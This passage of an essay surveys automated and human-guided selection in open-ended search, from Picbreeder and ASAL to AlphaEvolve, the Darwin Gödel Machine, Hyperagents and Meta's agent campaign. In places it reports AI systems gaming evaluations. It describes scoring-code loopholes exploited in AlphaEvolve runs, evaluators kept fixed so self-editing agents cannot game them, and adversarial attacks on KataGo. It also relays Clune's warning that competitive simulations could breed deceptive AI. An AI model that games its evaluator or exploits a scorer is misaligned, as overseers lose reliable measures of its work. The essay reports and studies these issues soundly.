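To find out how much the judge mattered, the researchers replaced CLIP in the illumination search. Comparing images by their raw pixels gave visibly poorer collections. DINOv2, a model trained on images without any text, did almost as well as CLIP. The researchers judged this by eye, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from what the models had learned about the structure of the visible world, and little from what CLIP had learned from text.

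In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) also used a model to choose the targets. Gemma-3, a small vision-language model, was given a video of the current Lenia world and proposed the next prompt, and ASAL evolved the world to match. They ran eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts and measured novelty as one minus the similarity to the closest earlier picture. When each round aimed only at the newest prompt, novelty rose by 0.009 between the first round and the last, compared with an average novelty of 0.052. When each round had to match the whole sequence of prompts, the change was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. The prompts also became repetitive. In a run that started with "a flower", Gemma-3 proposed the word "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

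### Favourites and narrowing

The same tendency appeared when Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored the balance of each archive's family tree, which is higher when descendants are divided more evenly among the branches. People scored 0.363 and the model 0.235. Making every choice within a session random raised the model's score only to 0.275, because it still favoured certain images when choosing which to branch.

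One likely cause is that the same model's preferences affected several steps. The model rated the images, the highest-rated ones appeared in the sample shown at the start of each session, and another copy of the model chose from that sample. On a website with hundreds of users, one user's favourite is usually an image that another would pass over. With 1,000 written personalities, the tree's score rose to 0.476, higher than the human score, though these were the archives that filled up with grey patterns.

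AI models also differ from one another in taste, and Earle and colleagues found distinct styles even among models of the same family. Two cheaper Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two versions of Qwen produced little else. In ASAL, by contrast, exchanging CLIP for DINOv2 made little difference. ASAL used its model only to measure how far apart two pictures are, and a fixed formula made the selection. The Picbreeder models selected images themselves, which leaves more room for a model's peculiarities to shape the result.

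### Whether a pretrained judge counts as human involvement

All these systems use automated selection, if that means that no person judges candidates during the run. Their designers still contributed a good deal beforehand. Zhang and colleagues told the model to look for interestingly different skills, Bradley and colleagues chose the genres and wrote the first examples, and Kumar and colleagues chose which kinds of simulated world to search. Many other people wrote the text and took the photographs in the training data.

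In human-coupled selection, a person's standards can change during the search. For example, the Picbreeder user who saw a car in an alien's face changed their mind about what to breed. A pretrained judge can respond to the archive in its prompt, so it may treat a task it once rated interesting as a repeat, but its general standards stay fixed after training. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* points out that guidance given to an open-ended system can become outdated as the system and its surroundings change, and a judge with fixed standards is one form of such guidance.

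Full automation would therefore require such a judge to recognise something valuable that no person has yet valued. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a model shown a growing archive of discoveries could do this, judging well beyond the range of human data. They report that they searched online for the worlds their system had written and did not find them, but they leave the question to future research. A reasonable argument for their view is that people, too, judge new things by standards they formed on old ones, and a model that has learned why a puzzle or a melody works may apply that knowledge to a new one. ASAL can also find new forms without judging their value, because it rewards any difference that its model can detect.

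The argument against starts from that last condition, because a difference that CLIP's numbers do not capture cannot affect selection, however important it might prove. A model's score is also least trustworthy for candidates far from anything in its training data, as the unrecognisable pictures with high confidence showed in 2015 and the grey patterns in 2026. The score alone cannot distinguish a real discovery from a mistake by the judge. Any judge, human or machine, who knew only what feathers had done so far would have found it hard to value early feathers correctly. But a group of people with different tastes might still have kept them for some unrelated reason, which a single model with strong preferences is less likely to do.

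The experiments can't settle this, because each checked the judge against things people already recognise, such as repeats, genres and the Game of Life. A direct test would train a judge only on material from before a certain date and see whether it picks out inventions or styles that people came to value later. On present evidence, it is safer to assume the answer is no for long searches, where small errors of taste can accumulate. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a search optimises against it. They propose retraining the judge on new human evaluations as often as necessary, which would bring people back into the selection at set points.

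## The case for removing people from selection

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the judge on new human evaluations, which keeps people involved for as long as the search runs. But one of the colleagues, Jeff Clune, had earlier used an essay on how to build *general AI* to make the fullest case for a process that would eventually need no human involvement. General AI roughly means AI at least as smart as people.

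### Algorithms that generate AI

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, starts from how most AI researchers work. They invent one component of intelligence at a time, such as a form of memory or a way to plan, and assume that someone will later fit dozens or hundreds of these components together. Clune proposes an *AI-generating algorithm* that would instead learn the components and their arrangement for itself. It has three parts:

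- *Learned architectures.* A program searches for the best wiring of a neural network, so no engineer has to design it.
- *Learned learning algorithms.* An outer search compares ways of learning and keeps those that let a network master new tasks fastest.
- *Generated environments.* A program invents the tasks and worlds in which agents train, decides what counts as success in each, and presents them in an order that suits what the agents can already do.

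Having a program generate the environments would take people furthest out of selection. Lehman and Stanley, by contrast, drew their mazes themselves. Clune considered generating environments the hardest and least studied part of his proposal. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the robots that cross them, was a first attempt.

Clune objects to the label "evolutionary approach", since gradient descent and other methods could do the outer search. He also argues more against designing by hand than against selecting by hand. But a person who designs neither the candidates nor the tests has little left to select. Clune thought, with great uncertainty, that this approach would probably reach general AI before the usual one.

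Five years later, Hughes and colleagues noted that recent progress had come mainly from models trained on huge collections of human text and images. They argued that such training alone was unlikely to produce a superhuman system, which would have to keep discovering things that no person could have told it. A model trained on a fixed collection stops surprising anyone who has learned what the collection contains. A collection that teaches discovery is also hard to assemble, because people seldom record how they arrived at ideas and inventions. A superhuman system therefore has to produce its own data by proposing ideas, testing them and building on those that pass.

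Language models could do much of this selection as stand-ins for a human observer. But Hughes and colleagues want people to stay involved. Under their definition, a system whose results become too complex for people to learn from is no longer open-ended to people. They think such a system may be unsafe and would be hard to use.

### Evolution had no breeder

Clune's most direct argument is that selection can produce intelligence without anyone choosing the survivors, because natural evolution produced the human mind that way. Stanley and colleagues add a reason to think engineers could copy evolution, which is that a process can be much simpler to program than the things it makes, such as a brain with trillions of connections.

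Evolution produced intelligence on Earth without people doing the selecting, which shows that such a process can succeed, but not how often it does. Anyone asking that question would live on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, even if it had failed on a billion others.

The more practical difficulty is computation. Clune describes the amount evolution needed as unfathomable, but bets that researchers can work out what made evolution so productive and reproduce it with far less. Past attempts are discouraging. For decades, researchers have built artificial worlds such as Tierra, Avida and Geb, where digital creatures compete and reproduce with no person judging them. According to Stanley and colleagues, the creatures learned to chase one another or grow faster, but did little else that would excite an onlooker. Clune blames the fixed surroundings, in which the creatures can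 adapt to one another but never face a new kind of problem. The argument from evolution therefore depends on generated environments, which are meant to fix this but are the part of the proposal that researchers understand least.

Evolution also had no goal, whereas an engineer wants a particular result. Traits that helped organisms leave descendants persisted, and intelligence happened to be one of them. Clune warns that a simulated world as competitive as nature could produce violent or deceptive AI because those traits helped it win.

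### Learned parts have replaced hand-made ones

Computer vision is Clune's main historical example. Programmers first tried to write whole vision systems by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures, and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let a network learn the detectors as well, and this worked better. By 2019, automated searches had also found network architectures that beat the best human designs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Clune expects the same to happen with learning algorithms and training environments.

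Selection could be the next hand-made part to be automated, and language models that judge tasks and stories suggest that the change has begun. But in computer vision, people still decided the correct answers after they stopped designing the detectors. Budd and Scarfe (2026) point out in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* that paid workers spent more than two years labelling ImageNet's 14 million images. Learned detectors replaced hand-designed ones because they reproduced those labels more accurately. This history shows that machines can find better ways to meet a human standard, but it is weaker evidence that they can replace the standard.

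### Too slow and too few

People can judge far fewer candidates than an automated run can, and Clune extends this argument to building training environments. Anyone who builds them by hand has to understand the agent well enough to know what it should learn next, and has to keep up as it learns. Automated methods can use more computing power as it becomes available. Clune cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods able to use huge amounts of computing power have tended to work best over the long run.

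This justifies removing people only if the number of judgements matters more than their quality. In Woolley and Stanley's hard maze, people working with novelty search needed 4.5 times fewer evaluations than novelty search alone, which suggests that quality can matter a great deal. However, computing power would need to double only a little more than twice to make up that difference, so cheaper computing could cancel it. More computing helps much less when the score is misleading, as closeness to the goal was in that maze.

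### Stepping stones that people would discard

People keep what looks interesting to them, so they may discard the ancestor of something valuable because it looks unremarkable. Stanley's example in Quanta Magazine is the flatworm, which had matching left and right sides long before its descendants had much intelligence. Nobody watching flatworms would have guessed that this symmetry had anything to do with intelligence.

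In an experiment Clune describes, a *generative teaching network* produces training images for a second network. A program measures how well the second network recognises real handwritten digits, and adjusts the first to improve that result. The resulting images were unrecognisable to people, yet the second network learned from them four times faster than from real digits. A person choosing training images by eye would almost certainly have rejected them.

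A program can also do without taste by keeping everything new. Go-Explore, which Clune, Stanley and others developed for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, stores every combination of location and possessions that the player's character reaches. It repeatedly returns to a stored situation and explores at random from there. Quanta Magazine reports that it beat the human world record. In both cases, though, the researchers had a reliable measure of final success, accuracy on real digits or progress in the game, so they didn't need a program that could judge what was worth achieving.

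Most of the evidence about lost stepping stones concerns fixed objectives rather than human taste. The unlikely ancestors of Picbreeder's Skull survived because people chose them, while a program with a fixed target failed to find the image again.

Both sides use the invention of the microwave oven as an example. Clune observes that rewarding devices for heating food a little faster would never have produced it, because the technology came from radar. Budd and Scarfe describe how Percy Spencer, an engineer, was working on a radar set in 1945 when he noticed that a chocolate bar in his pocket had melted and understood what that meant. The invention depended both on work that wasn't aimed at heating food and on a person who recognized the unexpected result.

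### AlphaGo Zero and its exact rules

The best precedent for doing without human judgement comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated a world champion, learned from the moves of human experts and from games against itself. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that they wanted to do without human knowledge because, for some problems, it may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

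AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that explores many possible continuations. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's results. The improved network then guides the search in the next games. Although this is reinforcement learning rather than evolution, it also replaces human judgement with an automatic test, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

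*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to chess, where the strongest programs relied on scoring formulas that experts had refined for decades. The paper's program, AlphaZero, outperformed those programs.

Human approval could have held these programs back. Hughes and colleagues note that AlphaGo found winning moves that professionals would rarely have played. A person vetting each move might have rejected them. But AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score doesn't measure the effect of human approval, because AlphaGo Zero went without both human games and other built-in knowledge.

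Go's exact rules make automated selection unusually easy. They allow unlimited practice games, determine who won each one, and limit the possible moves enough for a program to search them. Hughes and colleagues add that people can appreciate AlphaGo's discoveries largely because people invented the game. Clune says that no amount of practice at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

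Even in Go, judging every game correctly tests a program only on the games it plays. Budd and Scarfe describe how researchers led by Adam Gleave trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than AlphaGo. The new program won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it played badly by ordinary standards. After KataGo's developers trained it against such attacks, the attacks still worked 17.5 per cent of the time.

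### When a machine can check the answer

In mathematics, a program can check a formally written proof, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. Lean, a *proof checker*, tests whether every step of such a proof follows from the stated assumptions.

An exact check is valuable because even a small error rate produces many mistakes in a large search. Suppose a search produces a million candidate proofs, of which ten are correct. A judge who recognises all ten but also accepts one in a thousand of the wrong ones will keep about 1,010 proofs, about 1,000 of them wrong. A proof checker keeps only the ten. With a checker, the search can include ideas that look hopeless to an expert without risking a false result. Experts may still save time by suggesting where to look.

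An internal research model at Anthropic found the core of a new algorithm for *3-SAT* with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to improve the presentation, and the company published the result in October 2026. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination means testing up to 2ⁿ of them. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent for any method would be at least some fixed fraction of n. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted this with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, as √n does, for example. The result also has a formal version in Lean.

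This work shows that a machine can correctly answer an important question without a person judging its ideas along the way. Anthropic does not describe the work as evolutionary search, so it is not evidence for any particular way of breeding candidates.

Anthropic describes in more detail an earlier, partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem about prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, a staff member but not a mathematician, set the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 AI agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Tests and other agents eliminated the failures, but a person had chosen the problem and decided it deserved a second attempt.

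Someone also has to make sure that the checker is checking the right thing. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains this for an AI-written proof of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of a calculation on grids of numbers. The proof checker Lean can establish that the proof supports the formal statement in its files, but not that this statement captures everything the paper claims in ordinary language.

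### No exact test for "interesting"

A proof checker will accept any number of true but pointless theorems. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure ones. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Ramamohan Paturi, one of the researchers most closely associated with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, said after its refutation that human creativity remains central to guiding research. Russell Impagliazzo, another of those researchers, worried that people might be left mainly to verify what AI discovers.

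Clune's environment generator faces the same problem, because it needs a way to select worlds worth generating. Clune admits to having no answer but suggests two conditions. Training in earlier worlds should help agents learn the new one faster, and they should still have something to learn from it. Suppose a beginner needs 100 hours to master a new world. The world meets both conditions if experienced agents need 40 hours. It fails if they also need 100, because their earlier training didn't help, or if they succeed immediately, because they had nothing left to learn.

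But a world of trivial variations on a familiar task could pass both tests. To correct this, Zhang, Clune and colleagues later used a language model trained on human writing.

Attempts to measure open-endedness have had similar trouble. Mark Bedau proposed a set of statistics for it in 1992, and Geb passed the most demanding test based on them. But Stanley and colleagues point out that anyone watching Geb could see it fell far short of nature. They suspect that no entirely objective measure will work, because an innovation's value depends on its circumstances. For example, gears that help a bicycle up hills are an innovation only if there are hills and someone wants to climb them.

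Stanley therefore relies on people's "nose for the interesting", a phrase from an interview that Budd and Scarfe quote, and credits it with thousands of years of innovation. Budd and Scarfe add that people can often recognise good work that they could neither produce nor explain. Hughes and colleagues attribute human discovery to knowledge of the world that people acquire through biology and culture. When Stanley used Picbreeder, he saw a car in an alien's face, which he could notice only because he had seen cars all his life.

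A supporter of automation can reply that people's sense of what is interesting came from evolution and experience, so a machine could acquire one too. These arguments don't rule that out, but the machine would need either experience as broad as a person's or a large record of human judgements.

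## Systems that select automatically, and what people still decide

Several systems choose among hundreds or thousands of candidates without a person judging any of them during the run. Besides selecting candidates, one system generates its own training courses, others rewrite programs, and a recent one can also rewrite the procedure that improves it. People still decided what would count as success in every case.

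### POET breeds courses and walkers together

Clune's AI-generating algorithms would need a program that invents training environments. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes an early attempt, which evolves two-dimensional obstacle courses and trains a two-legged walker for each. It starts with one course and one walker. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) sets out the steps that follow:

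1. At set intervals, the program makes new courses. A course can have offspring only if its walker scores above a fixed minimum. The program picks some of these courses at random and mutates them, and the search favours courses unlike the existing ones.
2. Each walker trains on its own course.
3. The program tests every walker on every course. If a visitor outscores the resident walker, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

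The minimum score keeps the courses from getting harder faster than the walkers can learn, because a course that its walker can't handle isn't used to make new ones. The swaps let a skill learned on one course help on another. Suppose the walker on a hilly course scores 180, and a walker trained to jump gaps scores 210 on the same course. The second walker replaces the first and keeps training there, although nobody planned gaps as preparation for hills.

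POET's walkers solved many courses that direct training could not. A control method that trained walkers on increasingly difficult courses leading directly to each target also failed on them. This is good evidence that a program can find stepping stones on its own when a simple score captures success. People still chose the kind of world and the score, and according to *Enhanced POET* (2020), researchers would in effect have to redesign the original algorithm for any new domain. OMNI-EPIC later reduced that limitation by having language models write the worlds.

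### AlphaEvolve breeds programs that a test can score

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, using language models to mutate them. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple first program and an evaluation function, code that scores every candidate and that AlphaEvolve can't change.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes one cycle of the search. The system takes earlier programs from a database and a prompt from a pool, and a language model proposes a change to the code. The system compiles the new program, runs the evaluator on it and ranks the results. Only top-ranked programs that work correctly enter the database. To preserve variety, the system can divide the population into separate groups, called islands, or use MAP-Elites with features such as program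 length.

In AlphaEvolve, a fast model supplies a wide range of ideas and a more powerful one supplies fewer, deeper suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025). The system has helped design faster ways of multiplying matrices and has found new solutions to open mathematical problems. Other groups have since built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's own system. It still needs a suitable evaluator, and *EvoMaestro* restricts the method to problems whose solutions can be written as programs that a computer can run safely and score reliably.

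### The Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

In AlphaEvolve, the system that improves the programs stays the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead has a coding agent edit its own code. A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. Only this software evolves, while the model stays frozen. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the new system tests each change instead.

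1. The program picks a parent from an archive. At first the archive holds one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a feature, such as a tool that replaces a few lines instead of a whole file.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough it gets a further 50, and in one of the two experiments the strongest children got 140 more.
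5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores below its parent.

After 80 cycles, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The rise was larger on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided selection, from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, so nearly a third of the gain on those tasks did not carry over to the full benchmark.

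The models inside these agents are now old, but the improvements carried over to a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents with it, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

They also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent made every edit, scores rose early but soon levelled off. Without an archive, each agent had to build on the latest version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system could return to earlier versions. The lineage of its best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, at cycles 4 and 56, and a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage at cycle 4.

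### Hyperagents can change how they improve

An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, because that is programming too, but getting better at reviewing papers doesn't improve this skill. The Darwin Gödel Machine also depended on a fixed, human-written prompt to turn an agent's failures into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable as well.

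A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including itself. The meta agent's first instruction is to modify any part of the code. In each cycle, the system picks a parent, whose meta agent studies earlier agents and their results and then writes a changed copy of the parent. A fixed evaluator scores the copy, and the system adds every working copy to the archive.

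The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive and n is the number of working children the agent already has. Suppose the three best agents score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which makes m = 0.4, and have four children, one child and none. Their weights are 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.15, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.27 × 1 = 0.27. The agent with the lowest score of the three is the most likely to be chosen, since nobody has yet tried to build on it.

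On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267. The Darwin Gödel Machine had started higher and reached 0.307. The differences were larger in predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and in writing reward functions for a four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks not used in the search.

| Version | Paper acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
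| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improving procedure fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates what the system learned about papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Since each answer is yes or no, an agent that only fixed the format might get about half right. At least one of the five runs without an archive fixed it, since the confidence interval for that version reaches 0.560. The robot task is a better test of what the archive and the editable procedure contribute, though five runs is a small sample.

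The two bottom rows show how much human engineering adds, which is rarely measured. Rewriting one prompt for the new tasks raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores from zero to near the top of the table. The full hyperagent system did at least as well without that help, though its lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. The two systems did differ in the robot behaviour they produced. The task during the search was to design rewards for walking forward, while the final test required rewards that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The hyperagents almost always got the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted system often only got it to stand tall.

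Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system had become better at improving by moving evolved meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent made no progress in 50 cycles. The evolved ones started with the original task agent and raised its score by 0.620. They had developed methods that help with any task, such as tracking scores across generations and keeping notes. One note records that generation 55 predicted acceptances most accurately but was too harsh, and that a later change overcorrected, so the agent accepted 94 per cent of papers.

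There is less evidence that such gains keep compounding. After 200 cycles of further evolution on the grading task, runs that began with evolved hyperagents scored 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch. This difference could be due to chance.

The agents could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying model, the number of cycles or, in the main experiments, the formula for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to make runs comparable. In a preliminary test, they let the system change how parents were chosen. Other researchers have changed that rule themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

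### ASI-Evolve starts from the research literature

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, applied program evolution to the design of neural networks, the cleaning of training data and the algorithms that train models. Testing one candidate can take tens or hundreds of hours of processor time, so the system can't afford to explore blindly. Each round has four stages:

1. *Learn.* The system samples earlier candidates from its database and looks up related notes in a collection of human research findings. For network design, the collection held about 150 notes from 100 papers.
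2. *Design.* A language model writes a new program and explains the idea behind it.
3. *Experiment.* A procedure specified by the user runs the program and returns a score. Quick checks can reject broken candidates before the expensive run, and a language model can add its own rating.
4. *Analyse.* A model reads the full logs and writes a short report, which the system stores for later rounds.

In 1,773 rounds of network design, the system produced 1,350 candidates, 105 of which beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The best candidate beat it by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from recent human work. Evolved data-cleaning methods raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, and evolved training algorithms beat a standard one by up to 12.5 points on a mathematics test.

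Xu and colleagues also found in tests that the human notes sped up early progress without limiting what the system found later. The rule for sampling earlier candidates, which the user chooses from four options, had more effect on whether improvement continued. One ASI-Evolve author has said that people propose the initial aims and core ideas. This matches the set-up, in which people picked the baseline, supplied the literature and specified the test.

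### The decisions that remain

| System | Who chose the goal | Starting point | Test | Choice of parents | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Researchers | One course and one walker | Score on each course | Random among courses whose walker passes a minimum score | Set by the researchers; the method has no natural end |
| AlphaEvolve | User | The user's first program | The user's scoring code | Favours high scores, with islands or MAP-Elites | Set by the user, who can end or restart a run |
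| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | One simple coding agent | Coding benchmarks | Fixed rule that favours high scores and few children | 80 cycles |
| Hyperagents | Researchers | One simple hyperagent | Benchmarks, including past decisions on papers | Similar fixed rule | 80 to 200 cycles, depending on the task |
| ASI-Evolve | Researchers | An existing design and notes from papers | A procedure the user specifies | One of four rules, chosen by the user | 1,773 rounds for network design |

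Some of the tests used for automated selection also rely on earlier human judgements. The paper-acceptance task rewards agreement with conference reviewers' decisions, and the grading task rewards agreement with expert marks.

### Working out what to ask for

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians kept revising their goals, although the table makes choosing a goal look like a single decision at the start. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each on average. A typical series began with short trial runs, and only a later version ran for days.

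A mathematician used AlphaEvolve to look for the smallest set of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) that would cut every edge of a figure. The search easily found a set of the obvious size but then made no progress, because a set that missed a few edges scored no better than one that missed many. The mathematician asked whether near misses could earn partial credit, and the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges. For example, if the score were the number of hyperplanes plus one point for each missed edge, with lower scores better, five hyperplanes that missed 20 edges would score 25 and five that missed only 2 would score 7. The search could then favor the closer attempt, and a set of six that cut every edge would still rank first with a score of 6.

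People also learned how to phrase problems for AlphaEvolve. One classic problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve did better on this problem when users asked it to evolve a program that searches for an arrangement within a time limit than when they asked for the arrangement directly.

The mathematicians rarely read the programs, which could exceed a thousand lines. They looked at score charts and pictures of the results and decided whether a run deserved more time. One mathematician could see the score approaching the value of interest but judged that it would never reach it. Others let successful runs continue in the hope of a simpler solution. High scores sometimes came from loopholes in the scoring code, and closing them took a good deal of effort. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much the revisions improved the mathematics, but several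 participants have published papers on what they found.

### Runs with and without human steering

Few studies have run the same search with and without people. The largest is *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (2024), for which Walton, Evans and colleagues put a car-design program online in 2022. An evolutionary algorithm bred simple virtual cars to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. Visitors could watch without taking part, edit cars and enter them in the next generation, or pick from lists of earlier designs. The researchers recorded 808 usable sessions and compared the best car in the first generation with the best car found.

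| What the visitor did | Share of sessions | Average improvement | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watched | 50% | 124% | 7 minutes |
| Edited cars | 36% | 243% | 12 minutes |
| Edited cars and used the lists | 14% | 420% | 28 minutes |

Visitors sorted themselves into these groups, and the more active ones stayed longer, which also gave the algorithm more time. The table therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the visitors' designs. The difference between the two active groups was also not statistically significant.

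Three of the lists came from MAP-Elites and one was a random sample of earlier cars. Walton and colleagues compared the two kinds by giving 12 students with engineering training one list of each, without saying which was which. Nine spent more time on the MAP-Elites list. But when asked about the quality, variety and usefulness of the suggestions, five mostly favoured the random list, four mostly favoured the MAP-Elites list, and three had mixed views. Neither the time spent on a list nor the number of cars chosen from it was related to how good the final car was.

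One student used poor designs to get new ideas, and another found the lists most helpful once their own edits had stopped working. Walton and colleagues conclude that MAP-Elites had no convincing advantage over random suggestions and that a mixture of the two may work best. A designer who mainly wants something unexpected to react to may get little help from quality-diversity search, even if it keeps better candidates.

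Steering can also narrow a search. In *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), ordinary MAP-Elites explored more of the possible building layouts than a version steered by the user's choices, but the steered version found layouts closer to the user's taste. Human designers had not yet tried the steered version.

*A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025) makes a more recent comparison, using agents that build software tools rather than evolutionary search. It compares the same agents running fully automatically, with people involved throughout, and with people involved only at the beginning. People could immediately tell the agents things they could otherwise learn only by trial and error, if at all, such as which databases were available and where to find the access keys. The agents improved quickly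 after a few comments. This help consisted of information about the agents' surroundings rather than judgement about which candidate to keep.

An expert who helped design *EvoMaestro* spent a week using it to search for programs that route traffic in a large computing cluster. After the system had generated 92 candidates on its own, he noticed that the best ones used at most 20 of the 50 seconds they were allowed. He told the system to make candidates keep searching until just before the limit, and the best score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging that line with a different approach raised it to 45,000. He also banned a lineage that had grown complicated for little gain, and he let the system run unattended between interventions. The best of more than 200 programs scored 45,800.

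There was no parallel run without the expert, so the automatic search might have reached the same score. A separate study with 12 users compared *EvoMaestro* with an existing interface, but it measured whether people understood the search and could intervene, not whether the programs improved. Users rated their understanding at 6.2 out of 7 with *EvoMaestro* and 4.65 with the existing interface. Steering the search requires that understanding, which takes time to acquire. The expert spent about 16 hours on the task.

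### Automated research inside AI companies

AI companies now use such loops on their own models and infrastructure. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, about 150 people a month were using AlphaEvolve inside Google when the outside mathematicians began their trial. Xu and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling and FlashAttention, a routine that speeds up language models. *MLE Agents* describes a YouTube system that proposes and tests changes to the recommendation model in a fast offline loop and deploys them in a slower one. These examples show that companies use the method, but not what share of their research runs without people.

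Meta's *MLE Agents*, published in November 2026, gives a fuller account of one campaign. For 31 days, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the model that suggests searches before a user has typed anything. In each of 131 rounds, they proposed about seven changes and trained a version of the model with each, alongside a control run that measured random variation. The agents kept a change if it beat the control by a set margin. They tested 1,097 changes and kept 325, using about 360,000 hours of processor time. In a live test, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.15. Several of the changes used mechanisms the team had never tried.

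The 325 accepted changes can't all be counted as real improvements. Meta's engineers based the margin for acceptance on the average difference between repeated runs of the same model. If that variation follows a bell curve, a change with no effect would pass roughly one time in five. The engineers use the accepted changes to decide where to search next, and rely on the live test for evidence that the final model is better.

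People supervised the campaign at several points. They wrote the score, which weighted predicting clicks at 0.3 and predicting what users do afterwards at 0.7, because the latter had been a better guide to live results. They suggested ideas when progress stalled, checked that the accumulated changes made sense together, and ran the live test, which also showed that the new model made suggestions appear more slowly. The agents' score did not include speed, so the engineers had to decide whether the gain was worth the delay, and they launched the model.

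## Whether evolved systems fail outside the environment that selected them

Meta's engineers discovered the delay only when they tried the new model on real users. One objection to fully automated selection is that such surprises will be worse when no person has judged the candidates. A system might do well in the environment where it evolved and then fail, or do harm, among people.

### The argument step by step

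The objection has four steps, and the evidence for them gets weaker from the first to the last.

1. *Selection acts only on what makes a difference in the selection environment.* This follows from how selection works. A good habit that never affects a candidate's score or survival may appear by chance or come along with another trait, but selection won't preserve it.
2. *An environment built without people leaves out much of what matters among people*, such as their conventions, their goals and the ways they get in the way. This is true of many existing environments, though designers could put more in.
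3. *Systems selected there will therefore fail among people.* Experiments have found such failures in particular cases. That they are the general rule is a conjecture.
4. *Some of these systems will do harm.* This is also a conjecture, and it rests mainly on comparisons with biology.

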